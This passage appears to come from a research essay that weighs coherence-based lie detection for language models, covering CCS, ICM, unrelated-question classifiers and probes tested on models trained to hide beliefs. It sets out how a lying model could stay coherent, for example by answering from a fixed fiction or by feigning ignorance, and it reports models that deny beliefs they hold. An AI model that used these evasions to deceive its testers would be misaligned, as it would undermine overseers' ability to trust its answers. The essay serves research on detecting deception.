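The test needs fewer checks as honest models become more coherent. Telling a rate of 7% from an honest rate of 2% takes about 130 checks, although the gap is still five points. However, checks that involve the same lie are not independent, so more of them are needed. If the checks come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, the first example needs about 1,120 checks instead of 590.

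The honest rate is also usually unknown. If the tester estimates it from topics on which the model has no incentive to lie, the first example needs about 1,190 independent checks on those topics and as many on the suspect one. The topics would also have to be equally difficult for the model. Collins and colleagues found that students' coherence on a topic helped predict how much they knew about it, so a model that is honest but poorly informed about the suspect topic could also fail 25% of the checks. More checks would make the tester more certain that the two rates differ, but would not show whether dishonesty caused the difference.

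False alarms are a further problem if lies are rare. Suppose a model lies on 10 of 1,000 topics and the tester screens them all. The test will catch about nine of the lies but also raise about 50 false alarms, so only 15% of the alarms will be correct.

### Lies that break no rule

Many lies are consistent with a model's related answers. Suppose a power plant has two backup generators, each with a 50% chance of failing in a flood. They stand in the same basement, so a model believes that if one fails, the other will too, and its credence that both will fail is 0.5. But if it reports 0.5 for each generator, the rules of probability allow any credence from 0 to 0.5 that both will fail. The model can therefore report 0.05 and pass the check while understating the danger tenfold.

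The questioner can also ask about related probabilities. A credence of 0.05 in both generators failing requires a credence of 0.1 in the second failing if the first does, and 0.95 in at least one failing. The model's honest answers would be 1 and 0.5, so either would expose the lie. But the model can stay coherent by changing these two answers as well, so that together they describe a world in which the generators rarely fail together. The questioner then has to ask about other facts, such as where the generators stand and how high the water would rise. Honest answers to these might make 0.05 implausible, but they would make it incoherent only if the model also accepted that a flood that stops one generator must stop both.

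Some lies have few logical consequences. If a model denies having a hidden goal, little follows about its answers to other questions, but its behaviour may still reveal the goal. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a particular gender and to deny knowing it. One model translated "I went to the bakery" as "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

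In 78% of cases, the versions based on Qwen 3.6 27B answered new questions where gender was relevant by assuming the gender they had been trained to believe. This figure includes cases where only the model's reasoning revealed the assumption. The result supports comparing a model's answers with its behaviour. But Cooney and colleagues had trained these models to use the belief and to deny it only when asked, so a model that tried to hide its belief in everything it did might reveal it less often.

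### Fictions that are cheap to maintain

The third premise assumes that a liar starts from the truth and has to alter one answer after another. In their 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a system that would not have to do this. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. When people ask whether the diamond is safe, the AI could tell them what it knows, or it could predict what a person looking at the camera image would believe and give that as its answer. The report calls a system that does the second a "human simulator".

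A human simulator takes all its answers from one picture of the world, so they are as coherent as the beliefs of the person it simulates, and it never needs to work out which answers a lie affects. The model that lies about the stock could similarly change its four weights once and calculate all 14 answers from them, with no more work per answer than an honest model that used a table.

People are incoherent, so a faithful simulation of a person would contradict itself too, but its contradictions would look like those of an honest model. A stronger reply is that a model that acts on what it knows has to keep two pictures of the world and never confuse them. The French translation shows how the true picture can appear in a model's output, but a tester who only compares the model's answers with each other would miss this.

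An even simpler way for a model to lie is to answer 50% to every question, as if it had no relevant information. It would still pass seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues list. A model that instead answers every question with 0% or 100%, according to a simple made-up story, passes all ten, so lying could even lower the failure rate.

Models already keep up false stories with little prompting. The 15 roles in von Klinski and colleagues' tests included an astronomer who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth and a Victorian who blames disease on bad air. The instructions described each role without listing its false beliefs, but three models still contradicted basic facts on about 100 questions per role. The dataset doesn't show how often the models slipped, because it includes only questions on which all three stayed in role. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 stood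 by its lies in more than 80% of cases when asked follow-up questions, without being told to.

### Which side has the harder search

Finding a contradiction is computationally hard in general. This limits both the questioner and the liar, and which of them it limits more depends on the lie. Suppose a model claims that three colours are enough to colour Nevada and its five neighbours so that no two bordering states match. No such colouring exists, so a questioner who asks the model to colour the six states with them will find two bordering states with the same colour.

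Suppose a model has found a way to colour a large map with three colours but answers that it can't be done. It can keep up this lie with almost no computation by giving the same answer to every further question. To refute it, the questioner may have to find a colouring without help, which is an NP-complete problem and could take a great deal of computation.

Someone questioning a model has an advantage over someone questioning a person, because they can reset the conversation after each question. Pacchiardi and colleagues did this, so the model answered each question without access to the others. A model that makes up its lies as it goes along would have to make up compatible ones without access to its earlier answers. But a model that answers from a fixed fiction doesn't need those answers to stay consistent.

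The argument is therefore most convincing when a model improvises a lie about a fact with many known consequences and answers other questions honestly. It is weak when the model pretends not to know the answer, or when it can treat a fiction as a complete picture of the world.

### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have also used coherence to look for a model's beliefs in its internal activations. If a pattern in the activations follows the rules of probability, it might represent what the model believes. A lie would then appear as a mismatch between that pattern and the model's answer.

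Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed such a method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without telling it which statements are true:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for each version. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from the "Yes" versions, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
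3. Train a probe to turn the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ for the "Yes" version being true and p⁻ for the "No" version, that make the loss below as small as possible on average.

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this, so the second term penalises low confidence. The loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Because the loss pushes even well-founded uncertainty towards 0 or 1, the method can at best find yes/no beliefs, not credences. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on every question leaves the loss unchanged, so the method cannot identify which side is "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

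Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers was right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

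This was a promising sign that a probe could recover knowledge that a model's answers do not reflect. But when Burns and colleagues took activations from the part of UnifiedQA that produces the output, the misleading prompts lowered the accuracy of CCS too, from 81.0% to 73.5%. They acknowledge not testing the method on models that were actively lying.

### What else is coherent

CCS assumes that few things inside a model other than its knowledge satisfy the consistency rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question mentions an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero.

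The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, but in experiments training sometimes did. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, many CCS probes identified the added word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tracked her opinion instead of the review. This resembles the human simulator, although Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

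Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most, gave answers similar to those of CCS without using consistency. The consistency rule may therefore have contributed little to the original success.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found an even simpler failure in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained CCS probes on plain statements and their negations. The probes reached a low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. In the model's last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, so it had mostly learned to recognise the word "not". CCS subtracts the average activation of each group before training, which should have prevented this but did not.

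More rules would exclude some of these mistakes but not all. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the credence that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the credence that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1.

Collin Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could examine each one and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. The 2024 paper *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* describes an attempt to remove distracting features before training the probe, but the most prominent remaining feature may still not represent the model's knowledge.

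### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for coherence across a whole set of answers instead of within each pair. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a list of claims as true or false so as to maximise

U = α × Σᵢ log P(label i, given claim i and all the other labelled claims) − number of inconsistencies

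The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. The sum alone would reward giving every claim the same label. The inconsistency count prevents this with simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be right.

Finding the best labels for a long list of claims is computationally infeasible, so ICM uses an approximate search. It starts with about eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, repairs any inconsistencies and calculates the new score. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

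Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging solutions to maths problems and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. ICM correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. So its labels can be more accurate than those of human supervisors.

ICM's score measures how well the labels fit a pattern the model has learned, not whether they are true. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than chance, because the model had not learned to connect the sun with quality. The opposite failure matters more for detecting lies. If a model has learned what a flat-earther would say, it can predict each of a flat-earther's answers from the others, so the false labels could score well. *Self-Improvement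 as Coherence Optimization* (2026) presents ICM and similar methods as a search for the answers that are simplest to describe given what the model learned in training. False answers that follow a familiar fiction can also be simple to describe in this sense.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and a substitute for ICM that needs less compute under harder conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on normative political claims, which have no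 factual answer, as on maths.

Canavan and colleagues did not test models that deliberately interfere with the method. They warn that failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

### Questions unrelated to the lie

After a suspected lie, Pacchiardi and colleagues asked the model 48 fixed, unrelated yes/no questions. These included "Is it ever wrong to lie?", a request to choose randomly between yes and no, and a question in an invented language. A simple statistical classifier then used the answers to estimate the probability that the model had lied.

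They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They trained the classifier on lies that GPT-3.5 told when instructed to, and it separated new such lies from honest answers almost perfectly. The AUC was 0.76 in role-plays where lying would help the model reach a goal, such as selling a dog of an unhealthy breed.

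The classifier still gave a low probability of lying when Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, so it was not simply detecting false statements. Its scores also closely followed how likely the model was to lie in later answers. It seems to have detected a general tendency to lie rather than a contradiction between answers. This fits the objection to the second premise, because a model that lies for a purpose may answer every other question honestly. In the role-plays, a classifier that used only yes/no answers to unrelated factual questions had an AUC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

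### Lie detectors and verified beliefs

A wrong answer is easy to label as a lie when the model was told to lie, but it is harder to know whether a model trained to make false claims still believes the truth. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available test models and found little evidence of such a belief in most of them. They therefore trained 13 new models that reason before they answer, and used only answers in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

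They tested three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning. One used Pacchiardi and colleagues' unrelated questions, and the other two were probes. The Apollo probe uses activations from the suspect answer, and the Did-You-Lie probe uses those from the model's reply when asked whether it has just lied. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

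| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The Apollo probe's AUC shows that it gave most lies higher scores than honest answers, so part of its failure came from where Cooney and colleagues set the threshold. Another language model that read the suspect model's reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the test included only lies that the reasoning revealed, which favoured this method.

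Newer probes have done much better. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported on probes trained on 163,016 conversations. The conversation itself or a well-known fact usually showed whether a statement was false. The most flexible probe combines activations from several layers and many tokens. In a setting taken from Cooney and colleagues, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, the two models' conversations had the same form, but the probe still caught 94% of the lies, with a false alarm rate of 3%.

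A probe can still respond to something that accompanies lying. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by asking for a sum in square brackets and comparing "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. A probe that detects disobedience instead of falsehood would score the wrong answer as true. A second test used false answers that the context made more likely, and a third used false beliefs that a character held privately. Each of the eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one of the three tests. They then trained a new probe on elementary facts, adding examples of answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three.

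None of these evaluations measured whether lying made a model's credences less coherent, so they do not test the four-premise argument directly. A tester could do so with Cooney and colleagues' models by asking each one for its credences in related statements about its secret and about control topics, then asking the same questions of the original model, before it was trained to keep the secret. If lying causes incoherence, the trained model should fail more coherence checks than the original on the secret but not on the control topics.

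Even a positive result might not apply to the models that lie most skilfully. Researchers have to establish what a model believes before they can include it in such a test, and this is itself a form of lie detection. The test therefore leaves out any model that hides its beliefs too well for researchers to verify them.
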